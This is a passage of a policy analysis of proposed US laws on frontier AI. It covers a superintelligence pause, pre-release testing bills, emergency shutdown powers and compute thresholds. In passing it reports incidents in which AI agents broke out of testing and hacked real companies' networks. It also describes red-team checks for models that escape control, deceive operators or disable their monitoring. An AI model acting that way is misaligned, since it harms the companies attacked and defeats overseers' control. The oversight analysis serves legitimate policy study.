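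6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the threshold. The pause would therefore cover many models well behind the frontier, though Casar stressed that it would not stop all AI and spoke of possible "medical breakthroughs". The threshold is easier to apply than the definition of superintelligence, because a company can calculate before training whether a model will exceed it.

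The pause has no fixed end date and would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules. That could take a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, and a new department would also need the Senate to confirm a secretary. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by holding up appointments or funding, while the companies would have an unusually strong reason to want their regulator running.

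After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill would let officials refuse approval, which the voluntary framework does not. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor models throughout their development and use.

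People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Some people who build frontier models supported the bill. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and did not want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. Their support shows that some people inside the companies share the fear, but a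 handful of employees is too few to show how common it is there.

Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, but he did not endorse the ban and wanted "a more measured approach".

### The China objection

The main objection is that Chinese labs would continue while American ones stopped. Trump made this argument in general terms at the United Nations on September 22, the day before the sponsors released their text. He said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and added that the United States was well ahead of China.

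Sanders answered with a comparison to nuclear arms control, saying Ronald Reagan had understood that he "had to sit down with Gorbachev, a communist", and negotiate a treaty. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and would make it American policy to use tools such as export controls to stop other countries from developing it. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss limits on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

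This answer is reasonable on the permanent ban but poor on the pause. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 that both countries would destroy their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors to check. Reagan kept deploying American missiles while he waited for an agreement. The bill would require American companies to stop immediately, whatever China did.

Two of the executives whom Sanders has cited in support of slowing down made the same distinction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. Sanders's office quotes both in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged such resistance to a pause without an international agreement, but replied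 that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His reply supports regulating American companies but doesn't answer the question about China.

The length of the pause would matter a lot, because Chinese labs were only a few months behind in July. If the department took a year to set up, American companies could lose their lead. The Chinese labs might slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from and Washington could restrict their supply of advanced chips. The March bill on data centres would have banned chip exports to countries without similar protections, including China, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

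Sanders's stronger argument is that the United States may gain nothing by winning this race. Trump assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it, but Sanders thinks it "could act independently of human control", which would make it as dangerous to Americans as to anyone else. However, the pause would also stop many models that fall far short of superintelligence. Some of those would be useful to the American economy and armed forces, and Trump's argument about falling behind still applies to them.

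Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had signed all three of Casar's August letters. On the day the bill came out, he asked for something more modest, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

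## What testing rules did senators want written into law?

In their August letter, which Senator Adam Schiff's office published, the five senators wrote that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework". They asked the administration to work with Congress on something "public, durable, and technically grounded". A president can rewrite or revoke an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but changing a statute takes another act of Congress.

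The senators said little about what the law should require, and they did not endorse a bill. Their letter doesn't mention the testing bill that Warner, one of the letter's signers, had introduced 13 days earlier.

Other senators pushed for testing before or after August. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI regulation on October 7 (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Sanders threatened Senate action in August, but he wanted the companies to stop rather than submit to tests. In the House, Ted Lieu said on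 August 6 that Congress needed to get his AI bill "across the finish line this year" (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

Two Senate bills already before Congress would have forced developers to give the government access to their models before release. Neither would have let officials block a model for doing badly in the tests. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, contained the strongest power to stop a model but required no government testing.

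### The four bills

Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is S. 5061, and Hawley and Blumenthal's older *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is S. 2938. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Lau and colleagues list both House bills among those introduced in July.

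| | Voluntary framework | Warner's bill | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above a secret threshold of hacking ability; reportedly closed models only | Models that are very capable at tasks posing serious security, economic or health risks | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties for large developers | Systems that took over $100 million of computing, run by firms earning at least $500 million from them |
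| Who tests | Several agencies, including the NSA | NSA | Energy Department | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | Nobody |
| Before release | Up to 30 days of access, if the developer agrees | At least 21 days of access | Developer joins the programme and hands over what officials request | Developer publishes a risk report, at the latest on release | Nothing |
| Can officials block release? | No | No | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate | Yes, if they find an imminent catastrophic risk | No, but they can order a shutdown after an incident |
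| Penalties | None | At least $100,000 a day | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| What is published | Nothing | A register of frontier models | Nothing required | Risk reports, audits, final emergency orders and decisions to lift an order, with redactions | Voluntary shutdown standards |
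| State laws | Unaffected | Overrides only public-records laws | Not mentioned | Overrides rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports | Overrides only public-records laws |

Each of the four bills gives the main job to a different department. If Congress passed them all, a developer would answer to the NSA (part of the War Department), Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security.

### Compulsory access before release

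Warner introduced his bill as part of a larger AI package, and Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that he had made AI a defining issue of his reelection campaign. The bill would require a developer to give the NSA's AI security centre access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA could then test the model on its own computers without the company's filters, which would show what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards.

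The NSA would also run a secure test-bed, a closed environment in which operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure could see how the model affects their own systems before the public gets it. This is similar to the trusted partners stage of the voluntary framework, except that the NSA would set the terms of access, whereas Trump's order has the developer and the government choose the partners together.

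After testing, the NSA would share security guidance, which the developer could ignore. Sen. Warner's office (2026) describes this as a "mandatory secure testing environment", but the developer would only have to provide access. The law firm King & Spalding describes it better in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The firm points out that the bill doesn't cover what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, or how a company could dispute a result. Since release doesn't depend on the result, the company could presumably release the model on schedule in both cases.

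Warner's definition of a frontier model covers much more than hacking. A model would qualify if it performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety, so the bill would cover biological dangers, which Trump's order leaves out. The definition also includes models that someone "could" modify to reach that level, which might bring in ordinary open-weight models if a skilled group could fine-tune them for dangerous work.

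An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would determine which capabilities qualify. Its members would be outside experts, some of them from AI companies, and appointees of several agencies. The board would have to meet within 120 days of the law's passage, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing its evaluations and doesn't require the board to publish them. The bill also doesn't delay the duty to give the NSA access until the evaluations are done, so developers would probably spend the first months guessing whether their models were covered, much as they do under Trump's order.

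S. 2938 would send AI models for testing to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The department would have 90 days to set up a classified programme using red teams, testers who attack a system as a skilled adversary would. The programme would look for "adverse AI incidents", including a model escaping human control, deceiving its operators or endangering critical infrastructure. Hawley and Blumenthal also listed a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets among these incidents. A red team can check whether a model tries to disable its monitoring, but it is hard to see how a laboratory could test for damage to the labour market.

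Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, supply whatever officials needed for the tests, which could include the source code, weights and training data. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy the system. Deployment includes publishing an open-weight model, so the bill covers open-weight models, which the voluntary framework reportedly exempts. Warner's bill doesn't exempt them either. Both bills would in principle apply to a Chinese lab whose models Americans download, but the Attorney General would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing with no American assets.

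The bill bans deployment only if a developer fails to cooperate with testing, so a company that handed over everything and received a terrible report could release its model the next day. However, the bill doesn't define participation. An Energy Secretary might argue that a developer hasn't participated until the tests are finished, and the bill sets no time limit for finishing them. If the courts accepted that reading, the programme could work as a licensing system.

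Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have meant the programme partly to help work out what a permanent law should look like. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for long-term oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

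S. 2938 could also cover models that a company never releases, because it applies to developers once they take steps to start training a system for commercial use. Warner's access rule applies only to models on their way to market, so it would not have covered the internal prototype that helped OpenAI's agent break out in July unless OpenAI had been about to sell it.

### Private verifiers and emergency orders

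Obernolte and Trahan divided developers into three groups by size. Any developer that trained a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on it by the day of release, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessment done under its safety framework. The developer would also have to tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.

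A developer counts as large if it has revenue of more than $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Every three months, it would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

The strictest rules are for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by Commerce. The verifier would examine the company's safeguards at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to respond to its recommendations. The verifier would then judge whether the response was good enough. The reviews would not be tied to model releases, so a company could launch a new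 model between them. Commerce could order an extra review if it was worried.

Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping to build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. This comparison would be very difficult because a verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, with no reliable number for either.

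The bill also gives verifiers mixed incentives. The developer would choose and hire its own verifier. Commerce could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or approved unsafe models, which is a good reason to be strict. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed. Only people who were seriously injured, or the families of people who died, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct.

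The bill's emergency powers address the dispute over Fable 5 more directly than anything in the Senate bills. If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. Suppose this had been the law on June 12. Lutnick could still have acted that evening, with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. However, he would have had to:

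- describe where the danger came from "with reasonable particularity";
- state the criteria for lifting the order, and any fix that would satisfy them;
- explain in writing why he had skipped advance notice, if he had;
- send a copy to four congressional committees within three days.

Anthropic could have asked for a hearing within ten days, and Commerce would have had to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have had to show that the evidence supported the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would need a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, can be renewed and can be challenged in court.

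This procedure would answer much of what the five senators asked about criteria and appeals, and do so better than Warner's own bill, which does not cover restrictions imposed through export controls. But it might have been too slow to help Anthropic. The actual restrictions lasted 18 days, so they could have ended before a hearing. In the meantime, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The public might not have learned the reasons for the restrictions either, because Commerce would have to publish final orders and any written decision to lift an order, but not the provisional order.

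The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit directives like the one in June, but officials could probably avoid the limit by citing other risks. A Secretary worried about espionage, or about a hacking tool that might do $200 million of damage, would not be acting on an imminent catastrophic risk and could still try export controls.

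The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to models already in use. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes it as covering "the most powerful AI systems". Operators would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off these systems, and would have 15 days to report a serious incident. After an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask within 48 hours for the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would be automatically denied. The company could then appeal to a federal appeals court.

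Lieu argued in August that hacks by AI agents made the bill more urgent, but it might not cover the July incidents. An incident counts under the bill only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models of both OpenAI and Anthropic were undergoing tests when they attacked other companies. Homeland Security could argue that a test no longer counts as one once the model breaks into a real company's network. The text doesn't settle this, perhaps because the sponsors hadn't considered such a case. The published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

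The revenue test creates another gap. It is based on what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, a new model would be exempt until at least the following January, and an internal prototype would never be covered. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

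### What would happen to state laws

Congress had been arguing for some time about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. California and New York had passed their own laws on frontier models, and the governor of Illinois signed another on July 6. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's testing programme was voluntary.

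The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower in subject but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. It is unclear whether the word "new" exempts existing state laws. California could argue that its obligations are not new. A developer could answer that the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and that a ban on enforcement would make little sense if all existing laws were exempt.

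In return, state attorneys general could sign up to receive developers' incident reports and verifiers' assessments. They could also sue developers that broke the federal rules, unless the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violation. This would let states enforce the law even if the administration in Washington had no interest in doing so.

Neither Senate bill makes such a trade. Warner's bill exempts certain information that companies share with the government from state public-records laws but otherwise leaves state law unchanged. S. 2938 doesn't mention state laws, so they would normally remain in force unless they conflict with it. A developer would therefore have to satisfy the new federal testers and comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

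### One model under three sets of rules

Imagine an American developer with a new closed model that is extremely good at finding security holes. The developer trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it to a group of banks on September 15 and to everyone else on October 1.

Under the voluntary framework, the developer can ask whether its model is a covered frontier model. If it is, and the developer agrees to a review, officials could have access from August 16, 30 days before the banks do. The developer could also refuse. Trump's order sets no fine for refusing, but the developer would have to consider whether Commerce might then impose export controls.

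Warner's bill would set a firm deadline, but the date is unclear. The heading of the access rule refers to "public release", which would mean giving the NSA the model by September 10. The rule itself refers to introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce, which describes a sale to banks in several states, so a careful lawyer would choose August 25. The developer would also have to register the model before selling it. If the NSA then found that the model could break into payment software used by many banks, it would send the company guidance, but the company could go ahead with both releases without paying anything.

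If the developer ignored the law and launched on October 1, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that would keep the register, would have to notice and tell the Attorney General. The Attorney General would then have to give the company seven days to comply before suing. If the warning came on October 20, the company could withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA by October 27. It would apparently owe nothing for the 26 days it had been selling the model. Only a company that still did not comply would face the fine, which comes to at least $3 million for 30 days.

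Under S. 2938, September 15 is the date that counts, because deployment includes giving anyone access outside the developer's custody. By then the developer must have joined the Energy Department's programme and supplied whatever officials have requested. If it has, the banks can have their model on time. If it refuses to hand over, say, the training data but releases the model anyway, the fine for 30 days is at least:

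30 × $1,000,000 = $30,000,000

The bill offers no grace period.

Whether a $30 million fine would deter a company depends on its revenue. A developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's top group, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, would take in about $139 million a month on average. The minimum fine under S. 2938 would cost it 22% of a month's revenue, while the minimum under Warner's bill would cost it 2%. The largest labs earn much more, so even $30 million might seem to them a reasonable price for launching a month before a competitor. Neither bill sets a maximum fine or gives courts guidance on when to exceed the minimum.

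S. 2938 would not cover the same model if the developer had trained it with 9 × 10^25 operations, however good it was at hacking, so the Energy Department would have no role.

### The problem with 10^26

Companies can check whether a model will reach 10^26 operations before they train it, without having to agree on what "dangerous" means. The same is true of the lower threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. Biden's order on AI also used 10^26 to decide which developers had to report to the government. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

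The threshold works only if the most capable models also take the most computing to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave strong evidence that this is no longer reliably true. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act would have covered those models.

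Kaplan's statement doesn't identify the models, so Mythos 5, which caused so much alarm in June, may have been above the threshold. But a testing law that skips most of the year's releases from a leading lab has a serious gap. The gap will probably grow, because Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 could be matched in 2026 with about 0.7 × 10^26, and the second model would be exempt even though it was just as dangerous.

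If the Energy Department relied on outside estimates, it could easily assume that a model was covered when it wasn't. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Neither bill requires developers below the threshold to report how close they came, and a company planning a run slightly above 10^26 would have an obvious reason to trim it to stay under the threshold.

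The two bills also count computing differently. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text first, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. If the first stage took 7 × 10^25 operations and the second took 4 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act expressly adds the two stages together, so it would cover this model. S. 2938 refers only to the computing used to train the system, which probably includes both stages, but a company could argue that it doesn't.

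Neither definition covers distillation well. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house and use its answers to train a smaller one. The smaller model might gain much of the larger one's ability while staying far below the threshold, because neither bill clearly counts the computing used to train the larger one.

The AI Kill Switch Act measures computing in dollars, so as computing gets cheaper, a model has to use more of it to be covered. If a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rent falls to $1, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26. This makes the problem worse, because better algorithms mean that dangerous models need less computing.

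Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. The 10^25 threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill would probably catch many of the models that S. 2938 misses, but it would also catch a lot of harmless ones. That is a serious problem if the consequence is a pause, but more tolerable if it is a test. Congress could also cover every new model from any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI, since a company's budget is harder to disguise than the details of one training run. The FRONTIER Act already has spending criteria, but they apply only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold, and the safety framework has to cover only models above it.

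Another option is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss generally means a stronger model, however much computing went into it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how far they advance their models until their ability to monitor them catches up. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. By his description, loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

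Warner's definition is based on what a model can do rather than on any of these measurements, which is the right basis for a bill about dangerous capabilities. But a developer can't be sure whether a model meets the definition until someone has tested it, and someone has to decide which models to test. A sensible law might use a low compute or spending threshold to decide who must submit a model for a quick check, and a capability test to decide which models get the full review.

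Officials could not make that change on their own under either of the bills that use 10^26. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the number but not lower it. S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which could be based on capabilities, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it through a joint resolution that became law. The resolution would normally need the president's signature, as the original bill would.

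## Would a mandatory review work better than a voluntary one?

On August 3, Representative Ted Lieu complained in a post, reported by Common Dreams, that the review was "COMPLETELY VOLUNTARY". "That means any AI company can totally ignore it," he wrote. He referred to an "upcoming executive order", but Trump had signed the order two months earlier, so Lieu presumably meant the voluntary framework.

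Lieu was right that no company had to take part. A mandatory review would fix that, but it would not automatically cover more dangers, give testers more time or set out what officials should do about a bad result. Many other complaints were about the administration's secrecy and how much discretion it gave officials, and a mandatory review could have both problems too.

### Companies that decline

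Other Democrats had made Lieu's point on June 2, the day Trump signed the order. Don Beyer of Virginia, who co-chairs the bipartisan Congressional AI Caucus, called the "largely voluntary and classified approach" insufficient in his statement, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*. Warner was milder, describing the order as a belated "course correction" in *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026).

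Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, accepted that responsible developers had worked quickly with the government after the Mythos announcement, but doubted that this would always be the norm. He wrote in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the review "can't be bureaucratic" but "shouldn't be optional".

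Opponents of a mandate also cite Mythos, but as evidence that a mandate is unnecessary. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points out that Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and acted on it without a government order. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites CAISI's existing testing agreements as further evidence that cooperation works.

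But Anthropic had already decided to hold Mythos back, so it lost few sales by cooperating. A better test would be a developer with a finished product and a rival about to launch something similar. OpenAI was in roughly that position in June, and it delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. However, it had just watched Commerce force Anthropic's models offline, so its delay is weak evidence of what a company would do without that threat.

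In July, the Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps: companies could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, and the review could be too short to find the risks. A mandate would close only the first. A compulsory test limited to hacking would still miss biological dangers. Warner's bill covers those dangers, but a voluntary review could too, and his bill guarantees testers less time than Trump's order allows.

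More time requires more testers. A Lawfare article asks whether CAISI could handle all the models waiting for review, and cites Neil Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six in three months. If each took 30 days to review, officials would have about two on hand at any time:

6 × 30 ÷ 90 = 2

They would have had six with the 90-day reviews in the May version of the order. A mandatory review would make a staff shortage more serious, because developers would have to wait for the testers or Congress would have to let untested models through.

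Beyer also objected that the order set up ways to discover threats but no procedure for responding to them, and a mandate wouldn't necessarily fix that. Warner's bill has much the same problem, since the NSA would send developers guidance that they could ignore.

### The case for a voluntary review

The administration's main argument for a voluntary review was speed. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes the White House science office as saying it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Sacks said the order should apply only to models that make a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to updates like the one from Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Officials can also change their threshold whenever models improve, whereas changing the threshold in S. 2938 would take another law.

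Speed is an advantage of a voluntary review, but Congress could get most of it by requiring tests and letting an agency update the threshold. The need for speed therefore supports flexible rules more than it supports letting companies opt out.

Supporters of a voluntary review also hope that willing companies will be more open. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attacks by the company's own testers. Companies that volunteer might let their engineers answer freely, instead of having lawyers answer as narrowly as possible, as they might under a legal duty. This is plausible, but voluntary answers can also be incomplete. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to answer when Casar wrote to them in August, and he complained that both gave him incomplete answers.

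A mandatory review also raises fears of licensing. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which advanced AI would have to be "proven safe" before release, as medicines are. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) treats his remark as a sign of where policy might be heading, although Susie Wiles soon softened the remark.

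Critics of that idea worry most about competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in Chilson's newsletter, argues that big companies can survive legal costs and delays that would shut down a startup or a university lab. It also raises a constitutional problem. AI models produce text, and American courts are very hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government blocks speech before anyone has heard it.

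These objections are strong against a system that requires permission to release a model, but much weaker against a compulsory test with a fixed deadline and no veto. Warner's bill would delay a developer by at most a few weeks, and Congress could exempt small companies.

Some opponents would answer that a single bad incident could turn a compulsory test into a licence. They may be right, but a voluntary review can also become more binding over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard once most large companies join, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

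Protecting classified tests is a weaker reason to keep the review voluntary. S. 2938 would create a classified programme that developers have to join, so Congress could make the review mandatory and still keep the tests secret. But a mandate would add some security problems. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government collection of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. The collection would be larger if every developer had to contribute. Ropes & Gray also expects foreign developers to be wary of giving their models to an American spy agency. If the law required it, some might stay out of the American market.

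### "Voluntary" in name only

The Center for American Progress argues that the review isn't really voluntary. After Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline in June, every other developer knew what might happen if it displeased officials. Adam Conner writes in the think tank's critique that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which amounts to licensing.

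The libertarian Cato Institute had reached the same conclusion in July, when it called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It normally opposes licensing but thought this version was worse than the formal kind. A regulator like the Food and Drug Administration has to follow an established process and decide on technical grounds, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private with the White House.

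This argument is based on what happened to two companies in one month. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described their experience as a mixture of export-control threats, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed. But when officials finished the voluntary framework in August, no developer had declined a review under it, so nobody knew how officials would react to a refusal. The best evidence that they would compel companies to take part is Jeffrey Kessler's July testimony that Commerce had "tools" for companies that didn't follow the route in Trump's order.

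If the threat is real, it partly answers Lieu, because an American company with a model as capable as Mythos would be taking a serious risk by ignoring the review. But the threat is a poor substitute for a legal duty, because officials can't use it on a model they don't know about, and a court might rule that export controls don't cover access to AI. The June 12 directive also applied only to foreign nationals, so a developer that could check its users' nationality might refuse the review and keep selling at home.

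The same threat strengthens the five senators' complaint, because the more effective the threat is, the more power officials have under rules that nobody outside can read. Lieu thought the government was asking too little of the companies, while the senators thought it was exercising power without explaining itself. A law could address both complaints by imposing a duty on developers and limiting what officials could do to them.

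Conner wants that sort of law. He would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the decision. To show the danger of the current arrangement, he imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that anyone has tried this, but if officials did, it would be hard to discover because the procedure is unpublished.

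### Secrecy and discretion

People who argue about "voluntary" and "mandatory" review are often objecting to secret rules, or to rules that officials can change at will. Whether a review is mandatory is a separate choice from whether its rules are public and how easily officials can change them. The government's actions and Congress's proposals in 2025 and 2026 combined these choices in different ways.

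| | Must developers take part in testing or obey? | Can the public read the rules? | Who makes the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | No | No | Officials |
| June 12 directive | Yes, but it named only one company | Not when Commerce issued it | Officials |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | No | Yes | Congress |
| S. 2938 | Yes | Yes, though the tests are classified | Congress |

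In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute objects mainly to the secrecy. He argues that the purpose of testing is to let people trust a model because someone other than its developer has checked it. If nobody outside knows the criteria or the results, people have to take the government's word as well as the company's. Like Chilson, he would keep secret only the details that could help an attacker. He also asks whether a company could still be liable for damage after officials had approved a false safety claim. It is unclear whether the secret text answers that question.

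Londoño underrates one benefit of a secret review. If testers find that a model can break into payment software, the trusted partners can fix the software before criminals get the model, even if the public never hears about it. But secrecy does prevent outsiders from judging how well this works. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is usually far to Cato's left on technology, made the same complaint, saying the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

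Trump could settle much of this by publishing the voluntary framework, without making it mandatory or asking Congress for anything. But he or a later president could rewrite it at any time, which is why Londoño would prefer Congress to act. After the June 12 directive, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay in Chilson's newsletter, also called for a law with clear standards and civilian agencies in charge. Representative Lori Trahan agreed that civilians should be in charge, telling Nolan that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

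That would be a fourth choice, and it would be hard to fit with the Senate's testing bills, which rely on the NSA and the Energy Department. Those agencies have classified knowledge that a civilian tester would need, for example to recognise when a model's answer about a weapon is dangerously accurate. Congress could put a civilian agency in charge and have those two lend it their experts.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

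Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, found a problem with any review done just before release. In an August 5 letter to Bessent, which his office published with *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he noted that an internal OpenAI model had helped break into Hugging Face and that one of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was also internal. He quoted the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by Trump allies, which calls this the "undisclosed models" problem. The world's best models are usually newly trained ones that only a company's own staff can use.

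Banks asked what information about these models the government most needs, how hard it would be for China to steal them, and when companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially. He requested a staff briefing within 60 days. He also asked how a "FINRA for AI" would deal with unreleased models, but he did not call for mandatory testing.

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Banks had good reason to ask Bessent about it, because Bloomberg had reported in July that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind, developed with his involvement (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

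Like a voluntary review, a mandatory review before release would not cover a model while it is being trained or used only inside the company. To cover those stages, Congress would have to impose requirements on developers when they train a model or start using it internally, as the FRONTIER Act does with its quarterly reports. Inviting developers to take part is especially weak at these stages because officials may not know that a model exists.

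Banks also wanted Bessent to raise the subject with China. He proposed a test. If a policy would benefit the United States even when it acts alone, the United States can offer China a reciprocal deal without being worse off if China cheats. Checks on internal models could pass that test. Sanders and Casar's pause would pass only if one agreed with them that the United States should stop even while China continued.

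### What the companies wanted

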